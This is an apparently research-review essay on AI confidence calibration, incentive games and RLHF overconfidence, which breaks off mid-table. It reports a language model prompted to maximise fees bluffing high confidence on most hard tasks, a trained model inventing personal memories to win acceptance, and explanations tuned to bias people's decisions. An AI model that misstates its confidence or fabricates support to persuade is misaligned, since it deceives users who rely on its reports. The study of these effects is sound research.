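An adviser that reports its confidence honestly can still mislead people by choosing when to speak. Suppose a rule is right for 80 of 100 patients, but it contradicts the doctor on 30 of them and is right on only 20 of those 30. If the adviser speaks only when it disagrees, the doctor sees a stated confidence of 80% on advice that is right 67% of the time. Wolczynski and colleagues note that, because of this selection, the advice people see may be more or less accurate than its stated confidence. Developers therefore need to measure calibration on the advice that people receive.

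Silence can also mislead, because a doctor who hears nothing may assume that the adviser agrees when it has actually predicted that the doctor would ignore its advice.

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that the best recommendation can also depend on how often a person follows advice. In its example, going left earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. The best plan is to go right twice, but an inexperienced user acting alone goes left at the start and would choose at random at the second step.

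If this user follows each suggestion with probability $a$, an assistant that always suggests going right produces an average result of

$$\frac{1-a}{2} + a^2.$$

At $a = 0.4$ this is 0.46, less than the 0.5 the user gets alone. An assistant rewarded for the user's result should therefore suggest going left. This is good advice for that user, but it would be false to say that left is the best route in general. In simulations where users became less willing over time to accept suggestions, the assistant saved its suggestions for the most critical moments.

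### A fee for every accepted task

In Arghal and colleagues' game, the agent chooses what confidence to state. Its approval reward is a fee for every task the user gives it, even if the agent fails.

The game has two rounds. In each round, the user can do a task alone, which always succeeds but takes effort worth 0.50, or delegate it to the agent for a fee of 0.10. Success is worth 1. The agent succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. It knows whether its task is easy or hard, and it reports either 85% or 15%. Able agents get easy tasks 80% of the time, and less able agents get them 20% of the time.

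Some agents are honest and always report the true number, while strategic agents report whatever earns them the most. The user doesn't know which kind of agent this is or how able it is, but starts with an estimate of each. The user must delegate to find out whether the agent would succeed.

Doing the task alone is worth 0.50 to the user. Delegating is worth the chance of success minus 0.10, so it is the better choice only if that chance is above 60%. A user who could trust the reports would delegate the easy tasks, earning an average of 0.75 on each, and do the hard ones alone.

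In the last round, a strategic agent has no further reason to protect its reputation, so it claims 85% whenever the claim would earn the fee. Suppose the user thinks the agent has a 50% chance of being honest and a 50% chance of being able. Out of 100 tasks, an average of 50 are easy, and the agent reports all of these confidently. Of the 50 hard tasks, 25 come from strategic agents that bluff. Tasks with confident reports therefore succeed about 62% of the time, which is just enough for a user who knows about the bluffs to keep delegating.

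In the first round, a bluff may cost the agent its next fee. Let $\delta$ be the weight the agent puts on the first fee and $1-\delta$ the weight on the second. Suppose the user expects all strategic agents to bluff and will stop delegating after a failure. On a hard task, an honest report loses the first fee but secures the second, so it is worth $1-\delta$. A bluff earns the first fee and has a 15% chance of keeping the second, so it is worth $\delta + 0.15(1-\delta)$. The bluff is therefore worth more than the honest report when $\delta$ is above about 0.46.

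A failure does less damage to the agent's reputation if the user already trusted it. If the user initially saw a 50% chance that the agent was honest and a 50% chance that it was capable, a failure after a confident report lowers the estimated chance of honesty to 13%, and the user stops delegating. If both estimates began at 90%, the chance of honesty falls only to 75%, and the user continues to delegate. A strategic agent with this good a reputation can bluff on every hard task without losing anything.

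An agent that has a weaker reputation and cares more about the second fee should bluff on only some hard tasks. If it never bluffed, it could start bluffing without penalty, while always bluffing would make the penalty for a failure too large. Typically, it bluffs just often enough that one failure leaves the user undecided about delegating again.

The proof that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium (an outcome where neither side would gain by changing its behavior alone) leaves out cases where the final round goes needlessly badly for both sides. For instance, the user might reject every report even though both would do better if the user accepted the confident ones. If such cases are allowed, honesty in the first round can be part of an equilibrium, but only when the agent earns the same whatever it reports, so an agent with something to gain from its report never has an incentive to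 be fully honest.

The agent's incentive to exaggerate in this game comes entirely from the fee, because the user has no bias for the agent to correct. If the agent received the user's payoff instead of the fee, honest reporting would give both the best possible result, since the user would delegate exactly the easy tasks.

### How the language model played

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model. In the prompt, they explained the payoffs, stated the true chance of success and asked the model to maximise its fees. They also called the model "strategic" and wrote that such an agent's report need not match the truth. They didn't train the model on fees or team results, and they used a mathematical formula in place of a human user.

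The researchers tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight $\delta$, with about 20 reports for each kind of task in each combination. In 75 of the 100 combinations, the model claimed high confidence on at least half of the hard tasks. It understated its chances on fewer than 2% of easy tasks. The table compares how often it bluffed on hard tasks with what the theory predicts.

| User's trust | $\delta=0.05$ | $\delta=0.25$ | $\delta=0.45$ | $\delta=0.65$ |
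|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives a failure: observed | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Survives a failure: predicted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lost after a failure: observed | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| Lost after a failure: predicted | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| Too low for any report to matter: observed | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |

The model behaved as if a failed bluff could always make the user stop trusting it. Before each report, it had to estimate the fees that each option would earn. When its estimate was higher for one option, it chose that option 95% of the time, but its estimates were too pessimistic. When the user was certain to accept a confident report, the model put the chance of acceptance at 68% on average. When the next fee was guaranteed, it expected to earn only 44% of that fee. Training on actual fees would tend to correct both mistakes, so it would probably make the model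 bluff more.

The last row of the table suggests that the fee doesn't explain all of the bluffing. The model exaggerated on nearly half of the hard tasks even when, according to the theory, no report could earn it anything. It may have misjudged the user, or it may have played the strategic role that the prompt assigned.

The rate also depended on the wording of the prompt. Across five versions, the model bluffed on 56% to 86% of hard tasks, and the main results come from the version with the lowest rate. In a sixth version, which gave the payoffs but didn't explain what the user wanted, the model often assumed that dishonest agents say the opposite of the truth, so it understated its chances on easy tasks to get them. The researchers treated this as a misunderstanding and left that version out of their results.

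In the test with real mathematics questions, the game doubled the model's overconfidence, but this result is harder to interpret. Most of the increase came from a 6.1-percentage-point fall in accuracy, which the researchers couldn't explain. Stated confidence rose by only 3.5 points.

The reports became less informative inside the game. Average confidence was 28.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones outside the game, and 13.9 points higher inside it, where 56% of the reports were exactly 100%. Answers reported with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

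### What the bluffs cost the user

No amount of understanding could recover 71% of what a trusting user loses to the model's bluffs.

With only honest agents, the user who began with even chances of honesty and ability would average 0.625 per task, a gain of 0.125 over working alone. In a round where every strategic agent bluffs, the user averages 0.5125, so 90% of the gain disappears. Knowing about the bluffing doesn't help the user, because accepting confident reports and rejecting the others is still the best policy.

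Understanding the agent helps only if it leads the user to make different decisions. Users who trusted the agent least could sometimes avoid losses by refusing to delegate. For them, 59% of the loss was unrecoverable, compared with 95% for those who trusted it most.

More capable agents would reduce the harm but not remove it. If every agent were strategic, a trusting user would do worse with an agent than without one if fewer than 64% of agents were able. Even if all were able, the user would lose 36% of the possible gains.

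These figures depend partly on assumptions. The researchers measured only first-round reports and assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, where about two-thirds of the trusting user's loss occurs. For less able agents, they used the reports that the model gave when told it was able. In a smaller test, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when told it was less able.

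### The experiment still missing

None of these studies trained an agent on team results while letting it choose its reports freely.

| Study | What earned the reward | What the AI could report | Partners in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | the team's score | nothing | people |
| Musaffar and colleagues | a low team score | right or wrong answers | people |
| Wolczynski and colleagues | fewer errors and costly disagreements | advice with fixed confidence, or nothing | simulated |
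| Dieckow and Murena | the user's result | suggestions, or nothing | simulated |
| Arghal and colleagues | a fee for each accepted task, described in a prompt | any confidence | simulated |

The search by Vodrahalli and colleagues came closer to a direct test, but it adjusted only two numbers and relied on a fitted model of how people react. Later work has trained language models on readers' decisions, but a direct test would train an AI with real partners who follow advice too rarely or too often. It would reward the AI for the pair's results, let it state any level of confidence, and measure its calibration before and after training.

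By the usual statistical standards, such an experiment would need about 350 human decisions with each report to reliably detect a difference as large as the one in the opening case, between 60% and 70% accuracy. An AI that could choose among many levels of confidence, on many kinds of question, would need far more.

One practical approach would be to adapt the offline method that Hong and colleagues used. Researchers could first record people's decisions after showing them advice with randomly varied confidence, then train an adviser on the pairs' results and test it with new people. The variation would need to be random because confident advice in ordinary recordings is also more likely to be right, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the stated confidence from the effect of the answer's quality.

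## Language models rewarded for a reader's decisions

Three research groups have come closer to that missing experiment by training language models with rewards that depend on both a reader's response to their text and the right answer. These are team rewards, although a simulated reader takes the human's place during training.

Rewarding a language model for a reader's decisions can improve its calibration if the reader takes its stated confidence at face value. If the reader misjudges honest claims, the model again has an incentive to misreport its confidence.

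### Scoring a forecast made from a passage

A paragraph may contain a dozen claims, so it has no single confidence level to compare with a single outcome. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, therefore measured calibration in the reader instead of the text. Someone reads the paragraph, is later asked a question about its subject, and gives each possible answer a probability. The model is "linguistically calibrated" for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated, so the same paragraphs can meet the standard for one reader and not for another.

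Calibrated forecasts help readers make decisions. Suppose a reader loses 1 point for a wrong answer and 0.4 points for saying "I don't know". If the forecasts are calibrated, answering whenever the top answer has a probability above 60% gives an average loss at least as low as any other cut-off would, and the reader can calculate that loss in advance.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, as follows:

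1. They take a trivia question with a known answer and turn it into a request for a paragraph on the subject.
2. The model writes the paragraph.
3. A simulated reader lists the answers that the paragraph suggests and gives each a probability.
4. The reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.

For this to work, the model first had to express some doubt. The researchers sampled eight paragraphs on each subject from the original model and had Claude 2, a larger model, merge them into one. Claude based its confidence in each claim on how many of the eight paragraphs contained it. Fine-tuning on these summaries taught Llama to write the same way. When asked which book has a boy hiding in a barrel of apples, the final model gave *Treasure Island* 75%, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, and *Tom Sawyer* and "another book" 5% each.

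A literal reader of that paragraph assigns the right answer a probability of 75%, so the model's reward is $\ln 0.75 = -0.29$. If the right answer had been *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the reward would have been −1.90. Full certainty in a wrong answer would earn minus infinity, so the researchers never let the probability fall below 0.0001, which makes −9.2 the lowest possible reward. The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, and a literal reader's forecast matches the confidence stated in the text, so the model's expected reward is highest when it states its true chances. With two possible answers and a 70% chance of being right, its expected reward is −0.61 if it states 70% and −2.76 if it claims certainty.

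Claude 2 was also the original simulated reader, with instructions to ignore what it already knew. Using it on every training paragraph would have been expensive, so the researchers trained two smaller models to imitate its forecasts. One extracts the possible answers and the other gives each a probability. Because the second model scores each answer separately, its probabilities need not add up to 100%. A paragraph that led it to give every answer 100% would therefore earn the maximum reward whichever answer was right.

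Apart from a constant, the full reward is

$$\log f_y \;-\; \lambda\,\Big|1-\sum_{y'} f_{y'}\Big| \;-\; \beta\,\log\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_0(z)}.$$

Here $f_y$ is the surrogate's probability for the right answer, and the sum runs over all the answers it extracted. The second term removes the benefit of inflating the probabilities. Doubling them all, so that they add up to 2, raises the first term by $\ln 2 = 0.69$, but the second term then subtracts $\lambda = 5$. Band and colleagues prove that the rule is proper for any $\lambda$ above 1.

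The last term is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from the starting model. $\pi(z)$ is the trained model's probability of writing paragraph $z$, and $\pi_0(z)$ is the starting model's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.46 for a paragraph that has become 100 times as likely. The surrogate was trained on the starting model's paragraphs, so it might be inaccurate on very different ones, and the penalty limits how far the model can exploit those errors.

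The researchers compared the result with a model that they had rewarded only for including the right answer.

| Model | ECE, simulated reader | ECE, human readers | Accuracy, human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | 0.367 | 0.404 | 59.6% |
| Fine-tuned on summaries | 0.166 | 0.163 | 57.4% |
| Fine-tuned, then rewarded through the reader | 0.108 | 0.116 | 60.1% |

The first comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the model in the top row never learned to state its confidence, and readers treated nearly everything it wrote as certain. The summaries alone account for over three-quarters of the difference between the top and bottom rows. Rewarding the model for the reader's decisions then cut the remaining error by about a third, and the final model still used a wide range of confidence levels. It did less well on unfamiliar material such as biomedical questions,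 where it was right 39% of the time and had an ECE of 0.342. It was still badly overconfident on these questions, though less so than the model in the top row, which had an ECE of 0.620.

Band and colleagues tested 117 people as readers, kept the 15 who did best over two rounds, and later dropped five whose readings agreed poorly with Claude's. They told the readers to take the text literally and ignore their own knowledge. These precautions make sense for checking whether the surrogate interprets plain English correctly, but they also remove ordinary readers' distortions, such as the tendency in *Learning to Trust* to read a stated 50% as about 65%. The experiment therefore shows that the text is well calibrated for people who read it literally, which is close to showing that its stated confidence is accurate.

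### Training for a listener who accepts or rejects

In *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), the reader's response is simpler. A speaker model answers a trivia question, and a listener model accepts or rejects the answer. The researchers had Mistral-7B, another small open model, answer each of 10,000 questions ten times and show how confident it was. The same model played the listener. They told it to pretend to know nothing about the world and to accept answers that sounded confident. They also blanked out the answers, because the listener otherwise tended to accept those it would have given itself.

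They then ranked the possible outcomes:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one (equally good).
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

From this ranking they built 13,785 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same question. They trained the speaker by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. Because the listener judges answers by their tone, the speaker does best by sounding sure when it is right and doubtful when it is wrong. The game that Arghal and colleagues designed instead gave a fee for every acceptance, which with the same listener would reward sounding sure every time.

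Among answers the listener rejects, the ranking places wrong ones above right ones, so if a right answer and a wrong answer both sound doubtful, training favours the wrong one. This doesn't seem to have done much damage. Before training, Mistral was right on 59% of the questions it answered, and afterwards on 60%. It also declined to answer 25% of the questions, up from 1%, and would have got most of those wrong.

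As a control, the researchers trained the speaker on pairs of answers ranked only by whether they were right, which amounts to an indifferent reward. The listener found a randomly chosen right answer more convincing than a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time for the original model, 58% for the control and 74% for the speaker trained with the listener.

In the human test, five people played a trivia game in which a "teammate" supplied the answers. The researchers left out questions people could already answer.

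| | Original model | Trained with the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. Their decisions were correct 69% of the time, up from 52%. The gain is large, but the group was small, and its members had first passed a practice test with answers that were obviously confident or obviously unsure. The test might have excluded people who distrust a confident tone.

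A speaker can improve people's decisions without reporting its confidence accurately. The game's instructions gave people a point for each good decision and took away one point for accepting a wrong answer and half a point for rejecting a right one. Under those rules, accepting is the better choice when an answer is more than 57% likely to be right. As in the threshold model, a speaker trained on the same values would do best to sound as convincing at 60% as at 95%. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ranked outcomes without giving them values, but their method also doesn't reward the speaker for distinguishing between those two levels of confidence.

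The ranking also doesn't depend on whether the supporting details are true, so an invented memory that gets a right answer accepted counts as much as a real fact. The original model sometimes invented personal memories, such as seeing a film in the cinema, to back up an answer. After training, the model added more detail to its right answers and took a more authoritative tone, explaining one answer with "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The researchers don't report how many of these details were true.

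### Hints fitted to real decisions

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built the simulated reader in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* from real people's decisions. "Calibrating" here means fitting explanations to how people decide, not matching confidence to accuracy.

Participants read a short social-media post and decided whether a person or an AI had written it. Half of the posts were Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT, and GPT-5.4 had written the others from summaries of real posts. Below each post was a list of hints, such as "Look for informal emotive language", but no verdict on who or what had written it.

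The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, using hints written by three commercial models. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. They answered "human" about 60% of the time whether the post came from a person or an AI.

The researchers then trained a simulator to predict these decisions. A fixed copy of the open model Qwen 3.6 processes the post and the hints, and five small networks use its internal state to estimate the share of people who would answer "AI". The simulator correctly predicted 71.0% of individual decisions on new posts, compared with 60.8% for a version without the hints.

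If $q$ is the predicted chance that a person picks the right label, the reward for a set of hints is

$$\max(1+\ln q,\; -5),$$

minus small penalties for length and for drifting from the original model. Hints that would lead 90% of people to the right label earn 0.89, and hints that would lead only 10% there earn −1.30. For each post, Qwen wrote eight sets of hints, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

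In the final experiment, 693 new participants made 7,455 decisions with hints from one of four trained models. The estimates below adjust for the difficulty of the posts and the skill of the participants.

| What the training rewarded | Estimated human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right decisions by simulated people | 63.7% |
| Right decisions by a simulated language model | 55.1% |
| The model's own verdict being right | 54.6% |
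| Hints that another model preferred | 51.0% |

The second row shows how much the choice of reader matters. A language model in the volunteers' place was right 76.4% of the time, so it must have needed different help. The model in the third row identified 85.7% of posts correctly by itself, yet people using its hints did not do much better than chance. Every group got hints and none was simply given the model's answer, so the experiment can't show how much the best hints helped compared with no hints, or whether people would have done better with the answer.

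Shu and colleagues did not measure whether the trained hints were true, reflected how the model judged a post, or conveyed the right degree of confidence. The paper reports an ECE of 0.04, but this measures how well the simulator predicts people. The closest they came to checking hints was to search those from the commercial models for words that suggest one label or the other, such as "typo" or "polished". The wording matched the true label for 74.4% of human posts and 52.8% of AI posts.

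True descriptions of the same phrase can suggest either an AI or a human author. One AI-written post described its author as "pumped but pretty nervous". A hint about "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests an AI, while one about informal, emotive language suggests a person. In the first stage, people correctly judged 65.3% of AI posts when the hints' wording suggested an AI and 37.3% when it suggested a person. After training, the hints for another AI-written post mentioned "carefully balanced disclaimers" and smoothly structured sentences. For the same post, the model trained on another model's preferences mentioned "emotional authenticity". Training may therefore have taught the model to convey its verdict through its choice of adjectives, without indicating how sure it was.

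The logarithm in the reward may limit this kind of persuasion. Shu and colleagues point out that, for a post whose label is known, this reward ranks hints in the same order as plain accuracy would. But the model doesn't know the label when it writes the hints. Suppose that 70% of the posts that look a certain way to the model are AI-written. A reward equal to people's accuracy would be highest if the hints made everyone answer "AI", because people would then be right 70% of the time. The logarithmic reward is highest if the hints make 70% of people answer "AI", although people would then be right only 58% of the time. It favours hints that persuade people only as strongly as the evidence warrants, for the same reason that a proper scoring rule favours true probabilities. The researchers suggest comparing the two rewards in future work.

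In an earlier study, *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) studied explanations that score how much each piece of information, such as a person's age or occupation, contributed to an AI's recommendation. They fitted a model of how people respond to these scores, then adjusted random scores until the model predicted that people would make the decision the researchers wanted. The only constraint was that the scores had to support the AI's recommendation overall. The method didn't use any information about how the AI reached its recommendation, so the scores couldn't describe its reasoning.

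These explanations improved people's decisions on most tasks when that was the aim, and made people biased by sex or race when that was the aim instead. People generally noticed nothing wrong in either case. Shu and colleagues object that this method selects a response without clarifying the truth. Their own method differs in an important way because it aims at the right label, but it also rewards an explanation only for the decision that follows.

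### When the reader is biased

The three methods make different assumptions about the reader.

| | Band and colleagues | Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Shu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader in training | imitates Claude's literal reading | language model that judges by tone | simulator fitted to human decisions |
| Response | a probability for each answer | accept or reject | share of people choosing each label |
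| Penalty when the reader accepts a wrong answer | grows with the reader's certainty, to −9.2 | lowest rank, with no set size | grows with the share of people misled, to −5 |
| Reader's bias | little, by design | trusts a confident tone | leans towards "human" |

A heavy penalty for wrong answers doesn't offset a reader's bias. Suppose a reader subtracts ten percentage points from every stated confidence, and the model has a 70% chance of being right. The Brier score of the reader's forecast (lower is better) is as follows.

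| Confidence in the text | Reader's forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 0.22 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.21 |

The false report gets the better score because the expected score is best when $r(c) = p$, where $p$ is the true chance of being right and $r(c)$ is the reader's forecast after seeing a stated confidence $c$. The proper scoring rule therefore rewards the model for making the reader's forecast accurate, and the stated confidence is then accurate only if the reader takes it at face value, so that $r(c) = c$. Under Band and colleagues' definition, a model that always added ten points would be perfectly calibrated for this reader, who subtracts ten, and the reader ECE would be zero. The ECE of the model's stated confidence would be 0.1, and a reader who took it literally would be overconfident. Vodrahalli and colleagues found such an adjustment for real people by searching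 over two parameters, and a language model has far more ways to make one.

Fitting the text to the reader is more defensible when the text expresses confidence in words instead of numbers. "Likely" has no exact meaning, so a model that is 70% sure can reasonably choose whichever word its readers take to mean 70%. Band and colleagues suggest tailoring such phrases to particular groups of users, but readers within a group also disagree about what a phrase means. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore describes the confidence readers perceive in a text as a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its average is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and a larger $\alpha+\beta$ means closer agreement among readers.

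For example, two phrases might both convey 70% on average, one with parameters 7 and 3 and the other with 70 and 30. Readings would typically vary by about 14 percentage points for the first phrase and 5 for the second. Scoring each reader's forecast separately favours the clearer phrase, because the expected Brier score is 0.229 for the first and 0.212 for the second. Scoring only the average forecast would give both phrases the same score.

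The volunteers in the experiment by Shu and colleagues clearly leaned towards answering "human". A reward based on their decisions should therefore favour hints that push them towards answering "AI", and the results fit this. Compared with the best alternative, the trained hints raised estimated accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on AI-written posts and 4.8 on human-written ones. Part of the gain may come from pointing out better evidence, and part from making ordinary phrases sound AI-written. To separate the two, researchers could show the hints to readers without this bias and check whether they come to suspect AI more often than the posts justify.

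## What training on human ratings does to calibration

The last three experiments rewarded models when a reader made the right decision. Most widely used chatbots were instead trained with RLHF, which many researchers think makes them overconfident. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* argues that RLHF "systematically degrades" calibration because it rewards confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct.

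Raters' preferences may explain the overconfidence, but there are at least two other possible explanations. The reward may ignore confidence, so training doesn't correct a model that is overconfident. Optimisation may also push a model's outputs to extremes whatever the reward is for. Which explanation fits depends partly on what the researchers measured, because some studies use the probabilities a model assigns to its words and others use the confidence it states in its answers.

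### Probabilities that become too extreme

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made the problem widely known. It plotted the probabilities the model gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions against how often those answers were right. The two matched well before post-training (the stages, including RLHF, that turn a text predictor into an assistant) and less well afterwards.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had already reported that an RLHF-trained model looked very miscalibrated, but that setting its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on several different tests. A temperature above 1 makes a model's probabilities less extreme. When there are two possible answers, a temperature of 2.5 divides the log-odds by 2.5, so 89% becomes 70%.

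With two answers, raising the temperature pulls every probability towards 50% but keeps them in the same order, so it couldn't fix a model that had become most confident in answers that were pleasing but wrong. Its success here suggests that the probabilities still separated strong answers from weak ones and were merely too extreme. The paper warns that heavier training might do damage that a temperature can't undo. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports better results on RLHF-trained models from predicting a separate temperature for each token.

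A reward can make probabilities extreme even if it has nothing to do with confidence. Suppose that on questions of a certain kind, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and the model can't tell the cases apart. Let $q$ be the probability that it answers A. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, minimises the expected loss $-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. A reward of 1 for each right answer has the expected value

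$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. If the model started at 70% and training includes a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best odds of A against B are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\,e^{0.4/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, these odds are about 127 to 1, so the model answers A 99.2% of the time.

A model that gets one guess does best by always giving the answer it considers most likely. Similarly, someone who thinks rain is 70% likely, and may say only "rain" or "dry", should say "rain" every time. But the frequency of the answer then no longer matches the chance that it is true, so an expected calibration error (ECE) computed from the model's answer probabilities will show severe overconfidence. Researchers call this effect sharpening. It would occur in the same way whether the reward came from a person, a reward model or an answer key.

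### Overconfidence without raters

Training can make models overconfident even without human raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does this, especially on unfamiliar material, because the reward is the same whether a model answers with 51% or 99% confidence.

That is true of a confidence the model states alongside its answer, but not of the probability with which it gives the answer. In the example above, the expected reward is 0.504 if the model answers A 51% of the time and 0.696 if it does so 99% of the time, so the reward favours the more extreme probability. A reward that doesn't depend on stated confidence fails to correct inflated confidence but doesn't cause it, so some other part of training must have caused the drift that Damani and colleagues measured.

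Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared training methods on the same data, again without human raters. They further trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, on seven sets of questions. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability of its chosen label. For the rest, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

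Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, cut the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. This difference fits the sharpening account, since supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as the base model's training. But the training data included the same seven kinds of question as the test, and the "Is this answer correct?" version of each, so the fine-tuned model had practised the judgement that the test measured. The low ECE shows that miscalibration is easy to repair on familiar kinds of question.

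Their survey of five open models also includes one that fits the theory poorly. GLM-4, with 9 billion parameters, had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086 on the four multiple-choice and classification tasks, while the smaller Gemma 3 model reached 0.357 on one of them. Xie, Liu and Yao say that nearly all modern language models finish their training with reinforcement learning. If GLM-4 did too, reinforcement learning does not always cause severe sharpening.

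In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence in the meaning of an answer instead of its exact wording. They asked the model the same question many times, grouped the replies that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. If 70 of 100 replies name Paris in one form or another, the confidence is 70%. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions.

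Base models were well calibrated when they replied with a word or a sentence, but post-trained models weren't reliably calibrated in any style of reply. The study's theory explains why base models can be calibrated. Suppose a base model were 70% sure of its answers to a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its loss by giving those answers slightly less probability. Training should find such a simple improvement, provided the model can predict before it starts writing how likely it is to give each answer. Training on rewards doesn't guarantee this correction, because it no longer minimises that loss.

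The same study found poor calibration in base models that reasoned step by step before answering, even though these models had not been trained on human ratings or any other reward. The theory also explains this result, since a model that hasn't yet worked through a problem can't easily predict what answer it will reach. Current assistants often reason before they answer, so comparing a base model's quick reply with an assistant's reasoned one would overstate RLHF's effect on calibration.

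The chat format may also affect how confident a model is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work in which post-trained models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier output than when it came from a user.

### What models say about their confidence

Sharpened probabilities needn't lead to overconfident statements. A model can give the same answer every time and still say it is 70% sure. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) confirmed that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's probabilities. They then asked several RLHF-trained models to state a probability with each answer, and compared it with how often the model gave that answer in ten attempts.

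| Model | Questions | ECE, repeated answers | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | trivia | 0.140 | 0.068 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | science | 0.256 | 0.234 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | common misconceptions | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 |
| GPT-4 | science | 0.219 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4 | common misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 2 | trivia | 0.089 | 0.072 |
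| Claude 2 | science | 0.181 | 0.204 |
| Claude 2 | common misconceptions | 0.409 | 0.345 |

Stated confidence was the better guide in eight of these nine cases. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each helped further, cutting GPT-4's error on the science questions from 0.201 to 0.056. So these models could still express doubts that their repeated answers didn't reveal. On questions about common misconceptions, though, their stated confidence was still far too high. Tian and colleagues didn't measure stated confidence before RLHF, so the table can't show whether the training made it more or less accurate.

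*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared models before and after RLHF, though it counted expressions of certainty and doubt rather than measuring calibration. Three models from the GPT-3 family represented successive stages of training. The base model and the one with supervised fine-tuning used more hedges, such as "I think", than expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure". The RLHF model used more expressions of certainty than hedges. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions. The timing suggests that RLHF caused the change, at least in the GPT-3 models, but it doesn't show which feature of RLHF was responsible.

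### What raters and reward models favour

The same study used a public reward model to score the openings of possible answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings such as "The answer is" scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. In the human ratings used to train that model, people slightly disfavoured both certainty and hedging. Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% of the texts they preferred and 2.95% of those they rejected, while hedges appeared in 4.47% and 5.02% respectively.

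These ratings suggest that people mildly dislike hedging, but not that they reward bluster. The effect on a reader is similar, because a model that merely stops hedging will sound sure. In another part of the study, 25 people saw only how an answer began and chose whether to rely on it. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty, and on hedged openings only about 10% of the time.

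Even the dislike of hedging may come from a preference for accuracy. When language models answered multiple-choice questions, their hedged answers were right 32% of the time and those that expressed certainty 53%, so raters who cared only about accuracy would reject hedged answers more often. The reward model's preference looks much stronger than theirs would be. It scored plain answers 5.89 points above hedged ones, which under the standard formula means that raters would choose the plain answer 99.7% of the time. However, it scored only openings that contained no answer, so the gap might be smaller for complete replies.

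Hedged answers tend to be worse, so Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared identical responses that differed only in stated confidence. They took responses from a standard test set and attached a random high confidence score to one copy of each and a random low score to another, on a scale from 0 to 10. The reward models usually gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, whether the test set marked the response as good or bad.

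A bias in a reward model matters only if training can act on it. Leng and colleagues' experiments make it possible to check this directly, although their own conclusion is simpler. They trained copies of Llama 3 8B with an unmodified reward model, using PPO (proximal policy optimization, then the most common method for RLHF). They trained one copy on ordinary prompts. For another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked for a confidence score, which the reward model evaluated as part of the response.

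The paper says that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration, but in its own Llama 3 results calibration mostly improved, with ECE falling in nine of twelve comparisons. When the models were asked for their confidence, ECE rose in nine of the twelve. The table gives four examples in which the models answered directly. Its last three columns rely on the fact that a model's average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE if the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

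| Questions | ECE before | ECE, ordinary RLHF | ECE, confidence requested | Confidence before | Confidence, ordinary RLHF | Confidence, requested |
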